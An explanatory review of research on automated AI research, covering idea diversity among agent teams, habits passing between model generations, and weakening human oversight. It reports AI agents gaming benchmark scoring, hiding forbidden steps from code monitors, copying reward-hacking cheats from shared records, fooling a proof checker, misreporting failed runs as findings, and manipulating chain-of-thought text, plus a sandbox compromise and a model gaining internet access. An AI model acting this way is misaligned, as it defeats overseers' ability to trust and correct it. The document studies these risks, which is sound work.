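Chen and colleagues had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work together on each of ten alignment failures, after four other agents had surveyed the research literature. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They combined this measure over three to five benchmarks so that a method had to improve results on all of them.

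The agents converged strongly on a different method for each failure, usually one that was already prominent in the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another.

On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, though, the agents switched methods about halfway through. They began mostly with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, then moved to preference optimization because it was performing better. This is some evidence against a competency trap, since the agents had by then practiced fine-tuning for many rounds. The evidence would be stronger if preference optimization had started out worse and the agents had persisted with it.

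Across the ten failures, the variety of ideas stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while scores kept rising. Chen and colleagues conclude that variety doesn't correlate with performance. But teams made about 80% of their final gain in the first quarter of a run, before most of them had settled on one method. Early exploration may have produced much of that gain, or the easy improvements may have come first, as they do in most searches.

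A further experiment on sycophancy shows how much the choice of method can matter. The researchers repeated the search with some methods forbidden:

| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus learning from a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

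Each row is a single run, so the small difference between the first two may be noise. The larger gap suggests that a team stuck with supervised fine-tuning would have missed most of the available improvement, however well it built its data. The unrestricted agents also narrowed their search, but to a much better family of methods.

### Ideas from human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had published on at least one of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea after about six hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because they could test and revise their methods, which the people could not do, and because their result was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

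The researchers then started 30 runs from the human ideas. In each run, the agents implemented one person's idea faithfully and tried to improve it. After giving the idea a fair try, they could switch to something else if it clearly did better. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction.

Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. The researchers tested this on jailbreaks, with seven teams whose agents each got a different idea, seven whose agents all got the same idea and seven that got none. The teams with five ideas began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for those with one, but that lead disappeared within about 20 methods, or roughly four per agent. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to 92% of methods in one family and 8% in another. The teams without human ideas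 finished highest, though the difference was within the margin of error.

The human ideas may not have added much variety. AI judges rated the novelty of each idea on a scale from 1 to 100. The best human ideas scored 36 on sycophancy and 41 on power seeking, while the agents' best methods scored 39 and 42. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both worked mainly by training the model to give its own honest answer even under pressure. The human researchers resembled March's like-minded recruits, since they knew much the same literature that the agents had surveyed.

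### Rejecting familiar proposals

Another way to get variety is to reject obvious methods. Chen and colleagues repeated the search on sycophancy and power seeking with a Claude Sonnet 5 judge that approved only methods it rated above 60 out of 100 for surprise. Agents could resubmit as often as they liked.

The winning methods' novelty ratings rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. Much of this increase was automatic, since the judge had blocked everything it rated unsurprising. More usefully, benchmark scores didn't drop, and were higher than in the ordinary run on sycophancy and about the same on power seeking.

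The researchers also tested the winners with Petri, a tool in which one model stages difficult conversations with the trained model and another evaluates its behavior. The novel method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking but less safe on sycophancy, where it was only slightly better than no training. A novelty judge can therefore push agents toward good methods they would otherwise ignore, but it can't predict which unusual methods will work outside the benchmarks.

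Agents in both Anthropic studies sometimes tried to game the scoring, and the researchers discarded the cases they caught.

### A narrow search on a production model

Wen and colleagues had moved a method from small models to a large one. Chen and colleagues also searched directly on a large model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, tried to fix all ten failures at once. To keep the experiments cheap, the researchers let Sonnet 5 create training data but not invent training methods.

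Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That comparison favors the winning solution, because the production procedure has to do more than fix these ten failures. Sonnet 5 also picked the winner using the same kind of audit that produced the 65% figure.

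This shows that a search limited to training data can do well on a production model. Nobody ran a wider search on the checkpoint, so the size of any loss from the limit is unknown. A similar limit had eliminated most of the agents' gain on sycophancy in a small model.

### Why directions helped and ideas did not

The two studies gave agents different kinds of starting point. A vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals, leaves an agent many experiments to invent, whereas each human idea in the August study specified a complete method. Once an agent had implemented that method and compared its score with others on the leaderboard, it had little reason to try variations on it. Wen and colleagues' trouble with specific ideas fits this explanation, although Claude, rather than people, wrote those ideas.

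The problems also differed. *AIM* (2026), a paper on how automated researchers should manage ideas, argues that breadth matters most when there are many possible directions and only a few come close to the best result. Suppose a team picks at random from ten directions. If only one is excellent, trying three gives a 30% chance of finding it, and trying nine gives 90%. If five are excellent, trying three gives a 92% chance of finding at least one.

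Weak-to-strong supervision was probably closer to the first case, since careful tuning of published methods had reached only 0.23. For most of the alignment failures, the literature already contained a strong approach. The agents had read a survey of that literature, so they needed less breadth than a team choosing at random.

The negative result on human ideas rests on more runs than the positive result on assigned directions. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs with 30 others, then seven teams with seven others, while Wen and colleagues compared one team with another. It is reasonably well established that ideas like these don't improve results when given to agents that have already surveyed the field. The benefit of assigning vague directions is plausible but could be partly luck.

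### Separate teams with a shared record

Assigning directions resembles splitting a problem among separate teams in an organization. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this division of labor more directly. The agents tried to improve a small language model that had to fit in 16 megabytes and train within ten minutes on eight chips. In one team, each of ten agents had a specialty, such as the architecture, the optimizer or the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces. In another team, all ten agents had the same instructions.

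Both teams could read a shared record of earlier experiments and their results. The researchers also ran a single agent, and a team of specialists that could see only the current best score from the record. They grouped the proposals by wording and converted the entropy of the grouping into an effective number of ideas. A value of 41 means the proposals were as varied as if they were spread evenly over 41 groups.

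| Team | Effective number of ideas | Improvements in 200 experiments | Fall in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists | 135 | 16 | 0.73% |
| Ten identical agents | 41 | 10 | 0.60% |
| One agent | 62 | 14 | 0.52% |
| Ten specialists without the record | 122 | 3 | 0.33% |

Ten identical agents produced less varied ideas than one agent working alone, which fits the prediction that extra copies of a model add little variety. But the single agent spent 35 of its 200 experiments on one group of ideas, and 32 of those 35 crashed before training began.

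The last row shows that variety can be nearly useless without memory. The specialists without the record had ideas almost as varied as the first team's, but 61.5% of their experiments ran out of evaluation time, compared with 19% for specialists with the record. The best version of the model was already close to the time limit, and they could have learned this only from the record. The identical agents ran out of time almost as often (59%) even though they had the record, so specialization seems to have helped in some way beyond variety.

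The differences in loss between the first three teams are small, and each team had one run. People also chose the specialties beforehand. As in Wen and colleagues' study, agents explored widely after a person had assigned them different areas.

### Slow learners and delayed sharing

A lab could imitate March's slow learners by having agents wait before sharing what they learn with one another. The available experiments mostly compare sharing with no sharing, which is a cruder test than varying the delay.

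Agents that shared their findings generally did better. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a sycophancy run, the best result fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the gap. Repeated runs under the same conditions varied by more than that, so the researchers treat the drop as only suggestive. Wen and colleagues compared three ways of sharing and got the best results by copying every finding directly into each agent's workspace, where the agent could come across things it wouldn't have searched for.

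This is consistent with March, whose best results came when the organization learned quickly and its members learned slowly. The equivalent for agents, which neither Anthropic study tested, would be to record every result immediately but let each agent develop its own approach for a while before reading the record.

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) comes closer. It studied groups of agents writing scientific proposals and found that ideas stayed more varied when agents wrote their first thoughts without seeing other agents' ideas, or worked in isolated subgroups. Judges found only modest differences in quality. The paper also lists coordination between agents with different roles as a cause of early consensus, which seems to conflict with the success of Ning and colleagues' specialists. The likely difference is that those specialists each submitted their own experiments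 and never had to agree on a proposal.

An organization can also have some members explore while others refine. *SwarmResearch* (2026) has a managing agent divide a group into "explorers" and "optimizers" and keep the group's ideas varied. The manager's instructions forbid it to tell the others which specific ideas to work on. This lets an AI do the job that people did in Wen and colleagues' study while keeping its guidance loose.

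### Newcomers who have only forgotten

Turnover helped March's organization because newcomers brought beliefs it lacked. A lab can replace an agent with a fresh copy at any time, but the only difference is that the copy doesn't remember the earlier conversation.

Forgetting alone can help, according to Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*. They found that separate runs of the same agent on the same problem often got stuck at very different scores, each refining one kind of solution. Their remedy works as follows:

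1. Four agents start separately, and the one with the highest score continues alone.
2. After a third of the budget, four fresh agents receive copies of its files but not its conversation.
3. Each fresh agent works separately for about 6% of the total budget.
4. The best of the four continues alone, and the process repeats after two-thirds of the budget.

On 13 tasks, from packing shapes to locating the source of groundwater pollution, this procedure averaged 0.78 on a normalized scale. With the same total budget, a single long run averaged 0.47, and the best of four shorter separate runs averaged 0.54. The procedure had the highest average on every task except one in codebreaking, where the single long run scored highest.

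The researchers also tested the parts separately on 11 of the tasks. Clearing the conversation alone raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, creating several agents alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. In one shape-packing run, three of the four fresh agents stayed with the old kind of solution. The fourth switched to a very different kind on its first attempt, won the round and finished at 93.9, compared with 84.6 for the typical single run.

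Fresh starts don't always restore variety. Chen and colleagues' agents also began every round with an empty conversation, but they first read the leaderboard and a file of past results, and they still converged. A new agent that first reads which method is winning may behave much like the one it replaced.

These remedies also limit how long a new method is tried. In the two-routine example, routine B overtakes routine A only on its 12th use. If 6% of the budget covered only five uses, the agent trying B would lose to one that kept refining A, and B would disappear again. To escape a competency trap, a lab would have to let some agents keep working on a method while it still performed worse than the alternative. The runs that started from human ideas did something like this, since agents had to give each idea a fair try before abandoning it. Those runs uncovered no better method, though the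 human ideas were so similar to the agents' own that there may have been little to find.

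## Do habits pass from one model generation to the next?

A narrow search by one agent ends when its run ends. A lab can stay in a competency trap for years only if something carries the habit from each model to its successor. The likely carriers are training data that models write or select, logs of past research, code built around one method, and the evaluations that define success.

The evidence comes from experiments on single steps in this process, and none of them follows a research habit through several generations of real models. Such a study would also need a careful comparison, because different models already propose similar ideas when they start from the same papers. A new model could therefore tend toward the same methods as its predecessor without having inherited that tendency.

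### Training data that models write

Models already write some of the data that labs use for training. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. If a model's examples mostly use one training method, its successor may learn to prefer that method, just as models can from research papers. The habit would then be in the successor's weights, so deleting old notes would not remove it.

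In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on model output gradually lose information about the original human data, an effect called model collapse. Rare kinds of example tend to disappear, and in research these include unusual training methods.

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) measured how far fresh human text prevents this. They trained a small model on 8,000 human texts, such as tweets or Wikipedia paragraphs, and had it write more. They added its texts and new human ones to a pool, trained another model on 4,000 texts from the pool, and repeated this for 20 generations. Each generation started from a fresh base model, so only the text could carry anything over.

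On one set of tweets, quality and variety hardly fell when models wrote a sixteenth of the text added in each generation. The losses grew as that share rose to an eighth and then a quarter, and leveled off at about a half. They also varied by dataset: quality and variety both fell on one collection of Reddit posts but fell little on another.

Fresh human text may help only if it is about the right subject. Kovač and colleagues found that what a model wrote for one kind of website depended mainly on the human data from that kind of site, even when the model had trained on data from several kinds. If research works the same way, new human novels and news articles would do little to keep a model's training methods varied. A lab would need new human research, but people now write less than a tenth of the code that Anthropic merges. However, labs test code before they keep it, whereas the pool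 in this experiment included everything the models wrote.

Work from 2026 on self-play, in which models set problems for themselves or each other, found narrowing that is harder to see, and He and colleagues describe two examples. Li and colleagues (a different Li from the dashcam study's) had one model pose questions and another solve them. The questions kept varying on the surface while their underlying patterns narrowed. Mishra found a similar collapse in the problems self-improving reasoning systems practiced on and proposed rewarding these systems for covering more kinds of problem.

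### Data that models select

A model can also pass on a habit by deciding which examples to keep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a lab's research notes favor method A. A model filters them and keeps 60% of the notes that favor A, but only 40% of the equally good notes that don't. About 69% of the remaining notes then favor A. If the next model learns from these, writes new notes in the same proportion and filters them with the same bias, the share rises to 77%, and after five rounds of filtering in total it reaches 92%.

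Now suppose that people write half of each generation's notes, that 60% of these favor A in every generation, and that nobody filters them. The share favoring A settles at about 68%. The protection from human notes would weaken if researchers came to favor A because their agents did.

Real models seem to favor their own output. Hong found that they preferred it to better human work. According to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), earlier studies found that the bias extends to output from other models in the same family and persists after accounting for quality. A new model might therefore favor examples its predecessor wrote. The paper also raises the possibility that models simply prefer a certain style and write in it, but the effect on the training data would be much the same.

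More capable models may not solve this problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens to bad habits when a model trains on its own answers. They first trained open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways. They then applied consistency training, which teaches a model to respond similarly to related prompts or across repeated attempts. In most versions of the experiment, each model answered new prompts using a consistency method, such as choosing the answer it was most confident in, and then trained on those answers.

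Sycophancy decreased in only 25% of 174 runs, while reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) decreased in 63% of 175. Africa and Mani think the results differed because sycophancy was already the more consistent habit. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of agreement and praise, while reward hacks took many forms. If they are right, a preference for adjusting the optimizer, which shows up in run after run, might also get stronger, although the study did not test research habits.

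Selection seems to have caused much of the increase in sycophancy. When models trained on a single answer per prompt, with no scoring or selection, sycophancy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points. It rose by 4.2 points when they chose their most confident answer and by 7.8 when they revised their own drafts. Using a separate reward model to choose the answers also increased sycophancy, so a separate judge may not be enough to stop a habit from spreading.

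Earlier training on human feedback may offer more protection. In the Llama models compared, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions but barely changed it in the versions already trained on human feedback. All these results come from one round of training, in models deliberately taught to misbehave.

### Logs of past research

If a lab trains new models on records of earlier experiments, the models will also learn the mistakes in those records. In a pilot experiment described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A log could just as easily list a training method as a failure because an agent had chosen the wrong settings.

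Agents also readily copy what they find in a shared record. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass. Vaid told them not to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, for example by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

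In teams, agents could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats appeared in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
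| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first column is high for Luna partly because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, which led some agents to cheat even without an example. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

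These agents could pass only by cheating, so they weren't choosing between two methods that worked. The experiments show that an accepted practice can spread very quickly, but not that agents would copy an inferior method when a better one also passed.

The habit was also much weaker once a new agent took over. Some agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% broke the rule, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent received only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid considers it an open question whether an accepted cheat in a shared memory or a training set would cause lasting misalignment.

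A library of finished work may pass on more habits than notes do. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of theorem-proving agents. One agent found a way to fool the proof checker and saved it in its memory for future runs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick.

In incidents like this, it is hard to tell how much the sharing itself contributed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents that found a message board of exploits were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's later experiments avoid this problem because Vaid chose what each agent saw.

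Correcting the record partly reduced copying. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. Warnings worked best before a cheat was accepted. After a teammate's warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% for an accepted one.

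This suggests that labeling a failure "weak evidence" in a research log might not stop a successor from learning that the method failed. A lab could leave out of the training data any failed runs that were poorly tuned, or rerun them with better settings before including them.

### Code built around one method

A new model with no preference between two methods could still repeat its predecessor's choice, because the existing code makes one of them look better. In the earlier invented example, a month of optimization left the current method needing 50 units of compute and the neglected one needing 60. A successor that measured both accurately would choose the current method.

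Agents also have good reason to build on existing code, because it saves work. In the alignment experiments by Chen and colleagues, each result on the shared forum came with a snapshot of its code, so that other agents could extend it instead of starting over. Existing code doesn't save work for a method that needs a different structure. The study was not designed to show what a new model would do with the code it inherited.

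One of Vaid's results suggests that agents may copy one another's code more readily than people's. Agents copied 48 of 84 cheats that agents had written, but only 11 of 84 that the experimenters had written. The two sets may have differed in other ways, such as how clearly they showed what to do.

A more capable successor could break this link with little effort. If it could repeat the month of optimization on the alternative in a day, that method would soon need only 30 units, and the lab would see that it was better. Of the ways habits pass between generations, code may therefore be the easiest to interrupt, as long as somebody asks for this work on a method that currently looks worse.

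### Evaluations that outlast the models

An evaluation can preserve a choice even if a lab replaces the model, its training data and all of its code. For example, a five-minute test run rejects methods that improve slowly at first, no matter which model proposes them.

Checks on side effects can do this too. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's score on one of three tests of general ability. The safeguard is sensible, but it would also exclude a method that lowered ability during the allowed half hour of training and restored it later.

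Chen and colleagues used several tests, which makes it harder for one flawed measure to decide the outcome. When they ran a separate trial with only one benchmark, the gains did not generalize. They also hid another benchmark from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten alignment failures.

A hidden test becomes a little less useful each time a lab uses it to make a choice. If a lab used a test like the blind metric of He and colleagues to choose among training recipes for five successive models, the lab would gradually select recipes that suited that test.

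Agents can also shape training data to fit an evaluation. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of their agents' attempts, and one common form was building training data that imitated the benchmark. If a successor were trained on such data, its score would rise without a matching improvement in behavior, and the lab would have less reason to doubt the benchmark.

A lab can interrupt this by replacing its evaluations regularly and retesting rejected methods on the new ones. But new models' scores would then be hard to compare with those of old models, and staff would have to learn what a good result on the new test looks like. Using the familiar evaluation is itself a practiced routine, so a lab may keep using it after a better one is available.

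## Is oversight losing its people, its practice or its independence?

Human checking is also a routine, and a lab that stops doing it may find it hard to restart. Oversight can weaken because fewer people look at what AI produces, because the people who look have lost the skill to judge it, or because a model takes over the checking and makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. The evidence is clearest for the first of these. Studies disagree on whether experienced people lose their skills, and the labs have published little on how many errors a model shares with a reviewer model from the same family.

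### Human attention spread over more code

OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the company's main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have gone instead. Attendance has also fallen at the office hours that several teams held for troubleshooting. One team stopped its sessions and now spends the time improving its systems. (Kahn wrote that several teams had stopped, but OpenAI's own post mentions only one.)

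Technical support isn't oversight, but people who answer support questions learn what keeps breaking across a company. That presumably helps them notice when an agent's fix only hides a fault. If an agent solves a problem in a private session, the support team never hears about it.

People are still involved in the longer tasks, since over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour ones needed at least one human intervention. But Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that this figure doesn't separate researchers who understood the code from those who saw a bad result and told the agent to try again.

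Better figures on human review come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set out to double its engineers' output with AI. The study examined 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product.

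| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Combined with the table, this implies that people commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but a much smaller share of the total, and that about nine times as many changes got no human review.

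This doesn't seem to have harmed the company yet. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of all changes than before, and AI-written changes didn't seem to lead to extra bug fixes in the following two weeks. But these measures would miss a flaw that takes months to cause trouble, and the company may have applied its "AI-written" label mostly to safer changes.

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in review in open-source AI projects run by 224 organizations. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. These drops overstate the loss of review, because the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code. If reviewers had written as many comments as before, the rate would still have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. About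 80% of changes without traces of AI still got a human review. The main gap was in changes from 42 accounts that used automation to submit in bulk, where the share reviewed by a human fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

The only evidence from inside the labs is anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who made a scale of AI adoption. He put Anthropic at a step where people manage development only by exception, and said the company was pushing toward a step where Claude starts most of the agents.

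Other engineers report giving oversight more of their attention. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 answered both times. They found that 82% of participants said they spent less time writing code, and that their focus had shifted from creating software to directing, evaluating and correcting what AI produced. But if Bainbridge was right that people learn to supervise a system by running it, these engineers are doing less of the work that taught them what to look for.

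### Do experts get worse at a task they hand over?

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use it to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some now work with an AI system that highlights suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* that after clinics in Poland introduced AI, experienced doctors working without it found fewer adenomas than they had before. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway.

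| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, about a third with AI |
| Comparison | Three months before AI arrived and three months after | Before AI, with AI, and after its removal |
| What counts as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Experienced doctors' detection without AI | 28.4%, then 22.4% | 28.3%, then 27.2% |

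The Polish doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average, so a few months with AI would have had to undo a very well-practiced skill. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study compared different kinds of patients before and after, and that it isn't clear whether the clinics had assigned all the later ones at random to go without AI. Zhou also notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Changes over time or between seasons could also explain the drop, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

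Some of the objections are weaker than they look. The later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which should have raised detection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also argues that real skill loss is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in the number of adenomas per colonoscopy. That number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. However, the number of advanced growths, which matter most, did not change.

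The Norwegian trial is larger and followed each doctor through all three phases. Among experienced doctors, the odds of a detection after the AI's removal were 0.93 times what they had been before (margin of error 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside that range, so a loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway. But AI hadn't helped the experienced Norwegian doctors (they detected polyps in 26.7% of colonoscopies with it), and they may never have relied on it. The Polish clinics also kept using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors stopped using it completely.

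Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that the skill loss needs confirming and has no established remedy.

Experiments on programmers mostly test whether people learn less with AI, which is a different problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers work with an unfamiliar programming library and randomly gave some of them AI help. The group with AI scored 17% lower on a later skill test, and developers who delegated everything learned least, according to *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026). Bodkin and colleagues note that the skills that suffered included code reading and debugging, both of which a reviewer needs.

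*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment with 55 students. Those with AI scored 0.89 on the coding tasks, against 0.69 for those without, and finished one of the tasks in about half the time. Immediately afterwards they recalled less about their work (0.41 against 0.53), and 41% couldn't recall a single line of code, compared with 4% of the others. Two days later both groups remembered nearly as much as they had at first, so the students with AI had taken in less during the work rather than forgotten it faster. However, the test measured memory, and someone who can't recall a line of code may still be able to spot a mistake in it.

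*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that short experiments like these can't establish a lasting loss of skill. It cites longer-term evidence from 26,811 Chinese secondary students, whose homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell after they started using AI. It also describes a high-school mathematics experiment in which unrestricted AI lowered students' scores when they later worked without it, but a tutor designed to guide them avoided most of the harm.

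None of these studies tested AI researchers, but they suggest that in a lab the greater risk is to newcomers who mostly supervise agents. Senior staff might keep their skills for years, which would make the lab's oversight look healthier than it was.

### When the checker is a copy of the worker

In Chen and colleagues' experiments on alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents that invented training methods and the monitor that had to approve their code. Under the monitor's rules, a method could not copy behavior from the agent itself or another frontier model, use any benchmark data, or generate data with a larger model. Another monitor compared the code with the agent's written description and rejected the code if the two differed in any important way. Approval applied only to the exact code reviewed, so an agent that edited its program afterwards had to apply again.

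A reviewer from the same family can do this sort of work reasonably well. It starts without the author's train of thought, and comparing a program with a written rule doesn't require original ideas about research. It should also catch random slips, since a copy is unlikely to make the same ones.

A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent will do worse on errors that come from a belief they share. Suppose an agent's code contains 100 flaws and one reviewer misses 20 of them. A second reviewer who is equally good but has unrelated weaknesses would catch 16 of those 20, while one with identical weaknesses would catch none. If Opus 4.8 wrongly believes that a benchmark measures honesty, both the agent and the monitor may accept a method that raises the benchmark score without improving honesty. Models' tendency to prefer their own output could add to the problem.

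Some agents also tried to get their methods through the review by hiding a forbidden step. The researchers found these cases by monitoring the full record of each run, and nobody knows how many they missed. The study's strongest protections didn't depend on a model's judgment. The operating system kept the hidden test data out of the agents' reach, and a separate program blocked scoring for any unapproved method.

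Anthropic has a similar arrangement for its everyday code. It runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, even though Claude writes most of those changes. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that, in a retrospective test on bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai, the reviewer would have caught about a third before release. The checks in place at the time had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third is a real gain. But the test doesn't measure what human reviewers catch that Claude would miss, and a lab would need to know that before dropping them.

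*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that labs and other companies should drop human review of AI-written code. The paper's reason is that such review gives "no genuine assurance", because a model can write hundreds of plausible lines with subtle errors that only testing or exhaustive analysis would expose. Speed is another reason to drop it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as the new bottleneck at Anthropic. The point about subtle errors is a good argument against relying on a person who skims the changes, but it doesn't show that an agent will find the errors, particularly if it reasons like the agent that made them.

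Pairing a person with an AI reviewer doesn't automatically give two independent checks. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who used AI-written code reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The AI reviews had redirected the experts' attention, so their checks partly overlapped with the model's.

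Many monitors also depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. Kahn reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers this method less and less reliable, because advanced models can manipulate the text and sometimes finish complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to limit AI progress in general. The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar view in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

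### What the labs did when checks failed

After the July 2026 compromise, OpenAI shut down the service that runs containers, the isolated environments used in training, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. Computing for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows, and until early August most of what OpenAI's Astra-class models used went to testing the new protections.

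In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in AI training, its first in response to safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its safety framework committed it to pausing once a model reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability, and it had judged that Astra had reached that level. The written commitment therefore seems to have had some effect. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time, so the company could also change the terms.

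OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now has no live internet connection, and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also introduced safety cases, and it requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Its strongest models continually test the containment, another case of OpenAI's models checking controls meant for models like them.

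In August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By the end of November it had changed course. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, and that no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. That gives staff time to find problems before the model helps develop its successor, although two weeks is a short time to find problems that appear only with long use.

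Both companies have also given outsiders internal access. Anthropic gave six METR staff access like an employee's and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

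METR's earlier work shows what outsiders can add and how a company can limit it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The review accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the report, so the criticism apparently had some effect. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's October assessment.

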